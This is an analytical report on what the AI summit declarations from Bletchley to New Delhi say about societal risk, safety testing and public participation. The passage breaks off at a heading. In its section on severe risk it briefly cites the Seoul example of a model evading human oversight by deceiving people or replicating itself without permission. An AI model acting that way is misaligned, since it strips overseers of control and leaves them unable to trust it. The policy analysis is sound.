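# What international AI summit declarations say about societal risks and public engagement

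## The AI summits and how to read their declarations

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. A fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Heads of government or ministers attend, along with company executives, researchers and a smaller number of people from civil society groups such as charities, unions and rights organisations. Each summit so far has produced a joint text in which governments set out what they hope for from AI, what harms they think it may cause, and what they intend to do about those harms.

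The host has a good deal of freedom to choose a summit's subject. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026), in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, point out that the summits do not feed into traditional multilateral processes, and describe a drift in theme from safety to "action" and then to "impact". (Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research group critical of the large technology companies.) The Bletchley summit focused mainly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, while the New Delhi summit focused mainly on wider access to AI and its use for development.

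### The series so far

Press reports disagree on how many countries signed each text, so the figures below come from lists that governments published. The Bletchley list is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and the Seoul list is in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris list, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi list.

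| Date | Host | Text | Signatories | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | UK | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 21 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| 22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
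| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Miscounts of the signatories have ordinary causes. *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023), from New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ, gave Bletchley 29 countries plus the EU, but the official list has 29 entries, including the EU. For New Delhi, an Agence France-Presse report in Daily Sabah (2026) gave 86 countries, ThePrint (2026) gave 88, and *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), published by Global Government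 Forum a few days after the summit, gave 89. The number probably rose because governments kept endorsing the text after the summit closed.

"Signatory" is a loose word here. The Bletchley list is headed "The countries represented were", and the Indian ministry lists "endorsing" countries. A long list is also not evidence of a strong text. The New Delhi Declaration has the longest list, but the same Agence France-Presse report found no concrete commitments in it.

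### What kind of text a declaration is

A summit declaration is a political text that governments negotiate and endorse together. It is not a treaty, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty.

The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states or international organisations, under international law, by which they intend to create legal rights and duties. Diplomats often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they only intend to state aspirations. But some declarations are treaties, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the UK and China on Hong Kong.

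Whether an international agreement is legally binding depends on the participants' intention. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts on the development of international law, is drafting conclusions on how to determine this. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) sets out the draft as it stood in June. The draft describes a non-binding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. An express statement in the text that it is not binding is normally enough to show this. If there is no such statement, lawyers consider several elements together, including the circumstances of adoption and what the participants did afterwards.

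None of the summit declarations has a clause on its legal status, although the New Delhi signatories describe nearly every initiative they mention as "voluntary". The vocabulary is still a fair guide to that status. In a Council of Europe table of terminology, treaties have "parties" with "obligations" who "shall" do things, while non-binding texts have "participants" with "commitments" who "will" do them. The Paris and New Delhi texts both open with "participants", and none of the declarations uses "shall". EU officials explicitly treated the Paris statement as an "NBI", or non-binding instrument, in the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), and the New Delhi text has the same label in the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

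Under the *Guidance Note* from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, a text of "less-than-treaty status" expresses a political commitment and stays outside the country's treaty-making process. A government can therefore sign it quickly and easily neglect it afterwards. Treaties often provide for follow-up. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, for example, has a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined. The European Union's decision on joining covers which subjects its representatives should stay out of at those meetings. No summit declaration sets up a body to check on its signatories. The pressure to comply is political, because voters, campaigners and other governments can quote the text to a government that hasn't acted on it.

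Governments negotiate most of a declaration before their leaders arrive at the summit. EU member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. A version dated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX countries" where the number of participants would go. EU delegations had a revised New Delhi draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), six days before that summit began. Anyone who hopes to change the wording therefore has to reach the officials drafting it before the summit. A government can also approve a declaration without committing to everything in it. Italy voted for the Paris statement but reserved its position on joining the public-interest AI platform announced in it, saying that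 too few details were available.

Readers can easily confuse declarations with other summit documents, such as the chair's summary. This is the host's own account of the discussion, so it is good evidence of what someone said but poor evidence of what governments agreed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) mixes the UK's own priorities with points that participants raised, and includes bolder ideas than the declaration does. Multiple participants thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal or regulatory footing in due course, and someone suggested that in certain circumstances developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. The UK does not name the people who proposed either idea.

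The main company pledge is the set of commitments that 16 companies accepted at the Seoul summit. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces them in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments are voluntary by their own terms. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

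The record of such promises is mixed. According to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, but three had yet to give the UK's testers access by late April 2024. On the other hand, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies at a time when twenty had joined the Seoul pledge.

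The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), from the Bletchley summit, is a chair's statement, but it also lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in a plan to test new models. The list omits China, which had agreed to the Bletchley declaration a day earlier.

### Societal risk and severe risk

Societal risk is harm that AI may do to groups, institutions or society at large. Examples include a recruitment tool that marks down applications from women, benefits software that cuts off people who qualify and leaves them nobody to appeal to, and a cloned recording of a candidate's voice that circulates on the eve of an election. Societal risks also include job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. The Bletchley signatories saw significant risks in "domains of daily life" and listed housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility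 and justice. Deshmukh and colleagues stress labour, competition and children's safety online, and complain that the formal commitments cover these much less than possible future dangers from the most advanced systems.

The phrase "severe risk" comes from the Seoul texts, where ministers gave two examples. One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission.

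The distinction matters for safety testing, the structured trials of a model to find dangerous abilities, failures or harmful effects. Before a model is released, testers can check it in a laboratory for knowledge of pathogens. But whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends a good deal on who uses it, on which applicants and under what rules, so some of the harm can be seen only once the tool is in use.

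Still, the categories overlap. At Bletchley, governments listed deceptive content among the general issues and also named disinformation as something frontier systems may amplify. Job loss can fall into either category, depending on its scale. Redundancies at one call centre are a familiar societal harm, but if AI removed a large share of a country's jobs within a few years, few people would deny that the damage was severe. The Seoul ministers did not include employment in their examples, but they did not present those examples as a complete list.

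### How strong a promise is

Diplomats grade their verbs, and a scale with four steps is enough to compare the summit texts:

1. **Recognises or takes note.** The signatories acknowledge that something exists or is true, and promise nothing. In New Delhi they used "take note of" six times. In UN practice the phrase is weaker than it sounds: the UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision from the Assembly's President, describes such terms as neutral, expressing "neither approval nor disapproval".
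2. **Encourages or intends.** The signatories urge others to act, or state a direction for themselves. Typical phrases are "we encourage", "we aim" and "we plan to".
3. **Undertakes a named action.** At Bletchley, governments "resolve to support" an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
4. **Undertakes it with a date or a responsible body.** At Seoul, the 16 companies undertook to publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit.

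A statement's step depends on more than its verb. The Bletchley signatories also "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner", which has a strong verb but names no particular action, so it ranks as an intention. Adding a date is not enough to raise a statement above an intention either. The Seoul ministers wanted proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but they wrote that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition" of having proposals ready, which is also an intention. Small qualifiers weaken statements further. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" occurs five times in the Bletchley Declaration, once directly before "act".

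The scale measures only wording. Its top example is a voluntary promise by companies, which has no more legal force than a government's "take note of", and a weakly worded intention may be carried out when a stronger one is not.

### Who counts as the public

Public engagement can mean informing, consulting or deliberating. Informing is one-way communication, in which officials publish a text, stream a session or run a campaign. The New Delhi signatories mean this when they speak of "enhancing public awareness of AI capabilities". Consulting means asking people for their views, through a survey or an open call for comments, while remaining free to ignore the answers. In deliberation, a group of ordinary people, often selected by lottery, hears evidence, argues over it and makes recommendations. The authority that convened them promises beforehand to respond in public and give reasons, though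 it need not accept the recommendations.

The summit texts mostly use the word "multistakeholder" rather than "public engagement". In the Seoul Declaration, leaders listed the stakeholders as governments, the private sector, academia and civil society. The list does not include ordinary members of the public. A charity or union may well represent people whom AI affects, and may know the subject better than they do, but inviting its director does not consult those people directly.

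A multistakeholder meeting can therefore take place without reaching even the level of informing. Bletchley brought together about 150 representatives. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the summits as typically invite-only, with the second day reserved for closed conversations between governments and industry, and they call many of the participatory channels "box-checking". They are critics who want a different kind of summit, but the official texts offer little evidence against them on this point. In the Seoul pledge, companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders, including the public, in assessing their models, so a company that involves no one can keep the pledge by saying so.

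### Four questions for each text

The same four questions apply to every summit: which harms do the signatories name, what do they promise to do about them, what do they want tested, and who had a say?

In the Bletchley statement on safety testing, the participants named "national security, safety and societal risks" without specifying the societal ones. Most of the governments' promises were intentions. They "plan, depending on their circumstances," to invest in public capacity for testing. The UK went further and launched an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The tests were to cover frontier models before and after release, and to include abilities that might cause significant societal harm. The named participants were governments, the EU and AI companies. They announced a shared objective of supporting "public trust in AI safety",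 but gave the public no part in the testing.

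## The Bletchley Declaration, 2023: everyday harms acknowledged, frontier risks acted on

The governments at the Bletchley summit agreed their declaration on 1 November 2023, the opening day. Early in the text, they acknowledge that AI poses risks in areas such as housing, work, health and justice, and say that dealing with these risks is urgent. But the programme of work near the end covers only frontier AI.

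### The text in order

The declaration, as published on the UK government's website, opens by describing the benefits of AI and affirming that it should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. In the second paragraph, the signatories say that AI is already used across daily life and call this "a unique moment to act". They mean promoting AI as well as restraining it, and their examples are public services, food security, science, clean energy, biodiversity and climate.

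The declaration's third paragraph covers everyday risks. The signatories "welcome" international efforts to examine the effects of AI, and "the recognition that" a list of issues needs attention: human rights, transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability, regulation, safety, human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. They do not say who has recognised this or who should act, and they do not undertake to protect any of the things listed. After a note on deceptive content, they call all of these issues "critically important" and affirm "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

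The fourth paragraph covers frontier AI, which here includes some narrow systems, built for a single task, if they have dangerous capabilities. The signatories see risk mainly from people misusing the models on purpose and from the models failing to do what people intended. They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They call understanding these risks "especially urgent", so frontier risks already rank a little above everyday harms.

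In the fifth paragraph, the signatories resolve to work together on "the broad range of risks posed by AI" through existing international forums. On frontier risks, they resolve to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, to bring in more countries, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They would do some of this work through existing forums too, but would use future AI safety summits only for frontier risks.

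The signatories then say that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which includes testing it. They assign no comparable responsibility to the employers, landlords and public bodies that use AI to make decisions about people.

The eighth paragraph sets out "our agenda for addressing frontier AI risk", which has two items. Governments would identify safety risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of them. They would also develop policies in their own countries to match those risks, with evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise in the public sector. The agenda mentions society only once, as background, when it places the scientific work "in the context of a wider global approach" to understanding AI's impact "in our societies". Neither item mentions discrimination, privacy or work. A generous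 reader might argue that "AI safety risks of shared concern" could include a biased recruitment tool, but the introductory words limit both items to frontier AI risk.

In the declaration's last two paragraphs, the signatories promise to support a research network on frontier AI safety, keep up a global dialogue, and continue frontier safety research.

### Grading the promises

On the four-step scale, the main statements come out as follows.

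| Subject | Wording | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, fairness, bias, privacy and related issues | "affirm the necessity and urgency of addressing them" | 1, recognises |
| Deceptive content | "note the potential for unforeseen risks" | 1, recognises |
| National regulation | "recognise that countries should consider" a pro-innovation and proportionate approach | 1, recognises |
| Common principles and codes of conduct | "note the relevance of cooperation, where appropriate" | 1, recognises |
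| The broad range of AI risks | "resolve to work together in an inclusive manner" | 2, intends |
| Involving other partners | collaboration "should endeavour to engage and involve" them "as appropriate" | 2, encourages |
| Openness about harmful capabilities | "encourage all relevant actors" to provide it | 2, encourages |
| Frontier risks in general | "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | 2, intends |
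| The frontier agenda | "will focus on" shared evidence and national policies | 2, intends |
| Global dialogue | "resolve to sustain" it | 2, intends |
| Another summit | "look forward to meeting again in 2024" | 2, intends |
| Frontier safety research | "resolve to support" an international network and "to continue research" | 3, named action |

The first row is the hardest to classify. The phrase "necessity and urgency" is strong, and a campaigner can fairly quote it to a government that has done nothing about algorithmic discrimination. But the signatories don't say what should be done or who should do it, so a government could endorse the sentence without changing its employment, housing or data protection laws.

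Nothing in the declaration reaches step 4. The only date it sets for future work is 2024, for the next meeting, which took place in Seoul that May. Only research reaches step 3, and that grade is generous because the signatories name no budget, host or deadline for the research network. The promises on frontier risks are therefore stronger than those on everyday harms, but most are still intentions. The summit's more practical results, on government testing and an international science report, came from separate agreements a day later.

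### Where the public comes in

The word "public" occurs four times in the declaration. The signatories want to foster "public trust and confidence" in AI and provide good science for "the public good", where the public are people who should trust AI and benefit from it. They also want to use AI in "public services" and develop "public sector capability", where "public" refers to the state.

The declaration mentions civil society once, when the signatories say that nations, international forums, companies, civil society and academia "will need to work together". That list leaves out the general public, and the declaration has no provision for consulting or informing them. The word "inclusive" appears six times, but it mostly refers to countries and to access to the technology. The "inclusive global dialogue" in the last paragraph "engages existing international fora and other relevant initiatives".

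### Why the UK drew the line there

The UK had settled on this division more than a month before the summit. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction, a scoping paper first published on 25 September, officials said they would concentrate on misuse, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They did not wish to minimise "wider societal risks", including misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation, but they considered these "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's domestic ones. They cited work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, as well as the UK's own white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to complement this work without duplicating it.

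In the same paper, officials describe AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals and groups. By that definition, a recruitment tool that discriminates is a safety problem. Officials proposed dividing the work between the summit and other forums, and the merits of that plan depend on whether the other forums did the work left to them.

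Leaving societal harms to the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had some merit. The Council of Europe was already negotiating its treaty on AI and human rights, which it later completed, and a two-day meeting that tried to cover everything might well have achieved less on each subject. But China, whose presence at Bletchley the organisers counted as a success, belongs to none of these bodies, so it was left out of the main discussions of those harms.

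The domestic half of the argument was weaker. In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the UK would not rush to regulate (reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*). He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". That question is reasonable for models that nobody has built yet, but less persuasive for hiring software or automated benefits decisions, where researchers had years of evidence. Sunak explained the focus on catastrophe by saying that existential risks were not something people needed "to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about.

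The government's own background paper does not fit the division neatly either. On 25 October it published a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, which was not official policy. The paper sorts the risks of frontier models under three headings, and societal harms come first, ahead of misuse and loss of control. The section on them covers three subjects:

- **Information.** Cheap, realistic fakes could mislead people and also lower their trust in true information. The paper cites a finding from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, that 30% of adults who go online are unsure whether what they read is true, or don't consider the question.
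- **Work.** The effects are uncertain. Studies put IT, finance and law among the sectors most exposed to disruption, but new kinds of jobs might roughly make up for the lost ones, as they did before 1980.
- **Bias.** Models can absorb and magnify prejudices in their training data. Deleting race and gender from the data generally fails to solve this, because a model can infer them from names, locations and other details.

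The paper also warns that if a few companies dominate the market, consumers may have less choice and less say over their personal data. It links this to surveillance and "an erosion of democratic norms".

The UK's analysts treated bias, disruption at work and market power as risks of frontier AI as well as of older, simpler systems. On their account, an agenda on "frontier AI risk" should have had room for all three. The signatories singled out disinformation as a frontier concern, but they mentioned bias only among the everyday issues and employment only as an area where AI is in use, and they did not mention market power.

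### What the roundtables discussed

The discussions at Bletchley were broader than the declaration's agenda. Participants spent much of 1 November in eight roundtables. Three dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances in capability and loss of control, and four with what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The other, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, covered risks from "the integration of frontier AI into society", including crime, election disruption and global inequality.

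The roundtable chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly describe each session. In some of the strongest language, Schaake's group described societal risks from known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", applying the usual phrase for human extinction to institutions. The loss-of-control group was more cautious about its own subject, concluding that current models pose no existential risk but that there was not enough evidence to rule one out for future models.

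Schaake's group also proposed that governments use the tools they already have and clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI. Governments could use public procurement to show how to evaluate the technology. The group said tests of models should include "societal metrics" and account for the setting in which people use a model. Tests should also be continuous and look at whole workflows, because a static dataset reveals little about how a system behaves in an office or a hospital. The group also wanted governments to deliberately involve many kinds of citizens, including young people, for example by giving them seats on advisory boards.

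None of this could have much effect on the declaration, which governments agreed the same day. The chairs' summaries are not binding, but they are good evidence that participants raised subjects missing from the agenda. Participants called for action on current harms with the same energy and urgency as on frontier risks, according to the UK's summary of the whole summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summaries for 2 November, the second day, a roundtable on next steps concluded that one societal harm, AI disinformation around elections, called for rapid joint action by governments and industry.

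The call to involve the public also came up in the scientists' roundtable. Its chair, the UK's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, said on the closing livestream that decision-makers must find ways "to hear the public – not just consult with the public", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* review of the day. She said she had left inclusivity until last because it was the most important point.

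### Who was invited

Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, planned for about 100 people, but about 150 came. The technology news site UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported a post in which he attributed the limit to the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list has 46 entries under academia and civil society, 40 under industry, 27 governments besides the UK, and seven multilateral organisations. It dates from the day before the summit and is not a perfect record of attendance, because it includes New Zealand, which was absent, and omits Chile, which the declaration lists. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States.

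The list includes 46 organisations from academia and civil society, slightly more than from industry. Many are universities, and others are think tanks or groups that specialise in extreme risks from AI. A handful, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Center for Democracy & Technology, campaign on discrimination or digital rights. No trade union is on the list, although the UK had named mass automation as a societal risk.

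For everyone else, there were events beforehand. In the scoping paper's section on public engagement, officials wrote that frontier safety was "not merely a question for academics and technical experts". They offered the public a question-and-answer session with Clifford on X, another with the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, on LinkedIn, and a livestream of the keynote speeches. The UK government's summary of pre-summit engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also describes 24 events, mostly for people from business, research, charities and the media. Some attendees said that the government needed to hear public views, and that engaging citizens was central to finding out how AI affects society.

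A week after the summit, the government said in a statement that it had led "an inclusive public dialogue" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). That overstates what it did. An online question session allows some consultation, but only with people who happen to see it and choose to take part. The 24 events were a serious effort, but mainly to hear from organisations.

### The open letter and the replies

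In an open letter to Sunak two days before the summit, critics called the event "a missed opportunity". The letter's coordinators were the TUC (the federation of British trade unions), the Open Rights Group (which campaigns on digital rights) and Connected by Data (which wants communities to have a say over data and AI). Connected by Data also organised the People's Panel on AI, a citizens' panel held around the summit. Press reports usually put the signatories at more than 100 civil society organisations, though the TUC's own announcement also describes them as organisations, experts and campaigners. They included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the main American, European and international union federations.

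The signatories objected to the summit's subject and guest list. They called the summit "a closed door event", too concerned with remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They contrasted these risks with harms "felt in the here and now": an algorithm that fires someone, a lender that profiles applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and small businesses and artists squeezed out by large technology companies. They argued that dealing with these harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks".

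The signatories' central demand was that the communities most exposed to AI harms have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work after it. They also wanted governments to tackle the everyday harms, but proposed no particular law or institution. They called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", but did not claim that the UK had shut it out altogether. That description was fair, since two signatories, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla, were on the guest list. The complaint about workers was stronger, because no union was on the list.

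A second protest came from twelve organisations and individuals who had attended the summit. Their demands, set out in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), were more specific. They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first, and then to pass new ones that would require independent testing at every stage of an AI system's development and use, give people redress when things go wrong, and let regulators impose penalties. They rejected voluntary measures as a substitute. They also wanted future safety institutes to examine AI where people use it as well as in the laboratory, and to be clearly independent of industry. Schaake, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were among the signatories, who admitted that, with so few groups invited, they could offer only "the perspectives of a limited few".

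In Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?*, Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution said the main conversations also left out harm to data labellers, the workers who prepare the material AI models learn from.

The organisers defended the summit's scope by saying that its programme had included societal harms. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Clifford told a committee that the session on integration into society had covered bias and discrimination. He said the organisers "very much" saw these, along with misinformation and interference in elections, as "dimensions of safety". He also objected to singling these out as the short-term risks, because 2024 was close and people should treat all the risks as short-term. This is a good answer to the charge that the summit ignored present harms, but it does not explain why those harms, if they are dimensions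 of safety, dropped out of the agenda that governments signed.

Clifford addressed the company's influence over the proceedings, telling reporters that the roundtables had included a range of opinions and some "tough questions" for the AI firms. Reporters could not check this because the sessions were closed to them, but the Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, gave a similar account. She said that many people in the room had told the companies their safety policies were "not good enough", and she compared those policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework. But she agreed with the critics about attendance and wanted unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

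Jack Stilgoe, a professor of science and technology policy at University College London, had warned before the summit that civil society might be excluded. During the summit, he told PoliticsHome that he was "pleasantly surprised" by the diversity of voices.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival, welcomed the declaration. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) called it "an important step forward". He valued the agreement that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and the emphasis on the responsibility of the companies that build it. He was most heartened by the range of signatories, including Kenya, the United States and China, which suggested to him that countries had more room to agree than people often assume.

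He also had reservations, some of them similar to the critics'. He wrote that the safety policies leading companies had just published lacked key details, and that methods for testing models were still immature. Work on frontier risks, he added, "must not detract" from dealing with the concrete harms of systems already in use, many of which affect vulnerable people. He thought the real test would be whether governments cooperated on the practical steps that had to follow, and he hoped the next summit, in South Korea, would reach a consensus on international standards and monitoring.

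## Government safety testing and the international science report

On 2 November 2023, the day after governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, some of them took the first practical step by meeting leading AI companies and agreeing to work together on tests of new models. They wanted the tests to cover societal risks as well as threats to national security. Several governments then set up institutes to run the tests and linked them in an international network. By late 2026 these governments routinely tested for security risks, but the UK and the US had largely dropped societal risks from their institutes' work.

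### What governments and companies agreed

The governments at the session were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, along with the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including China and all those from Africa and Latin America, are not on the UK government's list. The list also includes no Chinese companies or civil society groups.

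The participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models, which is only the first step on the four-step scale. They said developers should devise and run their own safety tests, and governments recognised an "increasing role" in making sure that outsiders also evaluate the models developed in their countries. Since eight of the ten companies are American, most of that government work would fall to the US. Countries where people only use the models would still be responsible for protecting their own citizens. They might see the test results, which governments "plan" to share, but only "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately".

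They also planned to develop best practices, explore staff exchanges, and "in due course" agree on shared standards. These are all intentions, and only the UK made a firm undertaking, which was that its new AI Safety Institute would have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. That undertaking reaches the top step because it has a responsible body and an approximate date.

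Everything else stayed voluntary. No company promised to provide a model for testing, and the participants did not agree on what should happen if a model tested badly. A developer could therefore refuse access, or give access and release the model regardless of the results. Politico reported delays in access the following April, but these did not violate any rule.

The phrase "societal risks" occurs three times in the statement and "significant societal harms" once, without an example. In the declaration, governments had given a special responsibility only to the developers of frontier AI. The participants went further in one respect, agreeing that "deployers and users" also have a responsibility for safe use. An employer who screens applicants with a frontier model is a deployer, for example, but the participants did not suggest how anyone might check what such an employer does.

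### The Seoul statement and the network of institutes

The same ten countries and the EU took the plan further at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, this time without the companies. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), they commended the new AI safety institutes and said that joint work "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, exchanging evaluations, and monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents".

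"Societal risks" had disappeared from the wording. The item on monitoring harms came closest, since it could cover systems already in use.

The leaders also expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The UK government's press release described this as an agreement that "has committed nations to work together" to launch one, which is a stronger promise than the leaders had made. Institutes and government offices did launch the network six months later, at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations". The membership differed slightly from the Seoul list. Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy had no seats of their own, although the European Commission was a member.

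The US and UK institutes jointly tested a model before its release, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US institute.

In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members stayed the same, and the UK took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, describes the network's purpose as building common approaches to measuring "the capabilities of advanced AI". It also calls public trust "vital to AI adoption" but, like the 2023 statement, gives the public no role beyond trusting the technology.

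The network's members met again in Seoul in 2026, with companies and civil society organisations present, and completed their first guide to best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model, keep records and trace errors. Most of this would be as useful in testing for bias as in testing for knowledge of chemical weapons. Each institute's choice of tests depends on its government, and by then the British and American governments had both changed their instructions.

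### The British and American institutes turn to security

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said when he set up the UK institute in 2023 that it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones. The Independent cited this promise in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The institute would continue to consider possible danger from the models themselves.

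The government gave two different accounts of how much had changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus "from the start has been on security", as Fortune (2025) reported. But the Independent reported that the institute's remit at the time still covered the wider societal impacts of AI. These statements are consistent only if the institute was already doing little about bias.

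Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" about the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. UKTN (2025) reported that Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the rebranding "disappointing" and accused the government of downgrading its ethical standards.

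Kyle told the committee that his department was addressing bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports solutions to discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI responsibly. This resembles the UK's argument before Bletchley, when officials left societal harms to other forums. But he did not say that either programme would do what the institute was particularly good at, testing new models before release. He also wrote that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations", without citing a survey or consultation.

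In the US, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further and changed both the name and much of the purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted CAISI to evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. It would also defend American interests abroad against regulation the administration considers burdensome.

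"Demonstrable" is an odd word here, because researchers have demonstrated bias in AI systems many times, while the evidence that a model could help a terrorist build a weapon is necessarily less direct. Lutnick's "such as" allows for other risks, but all three of his examples concern security.

CAISI remained part of NIST and became industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. Its tests are voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have provided models for testing before release since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes mandatory approval of models.

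### Why societal harms are harder to test

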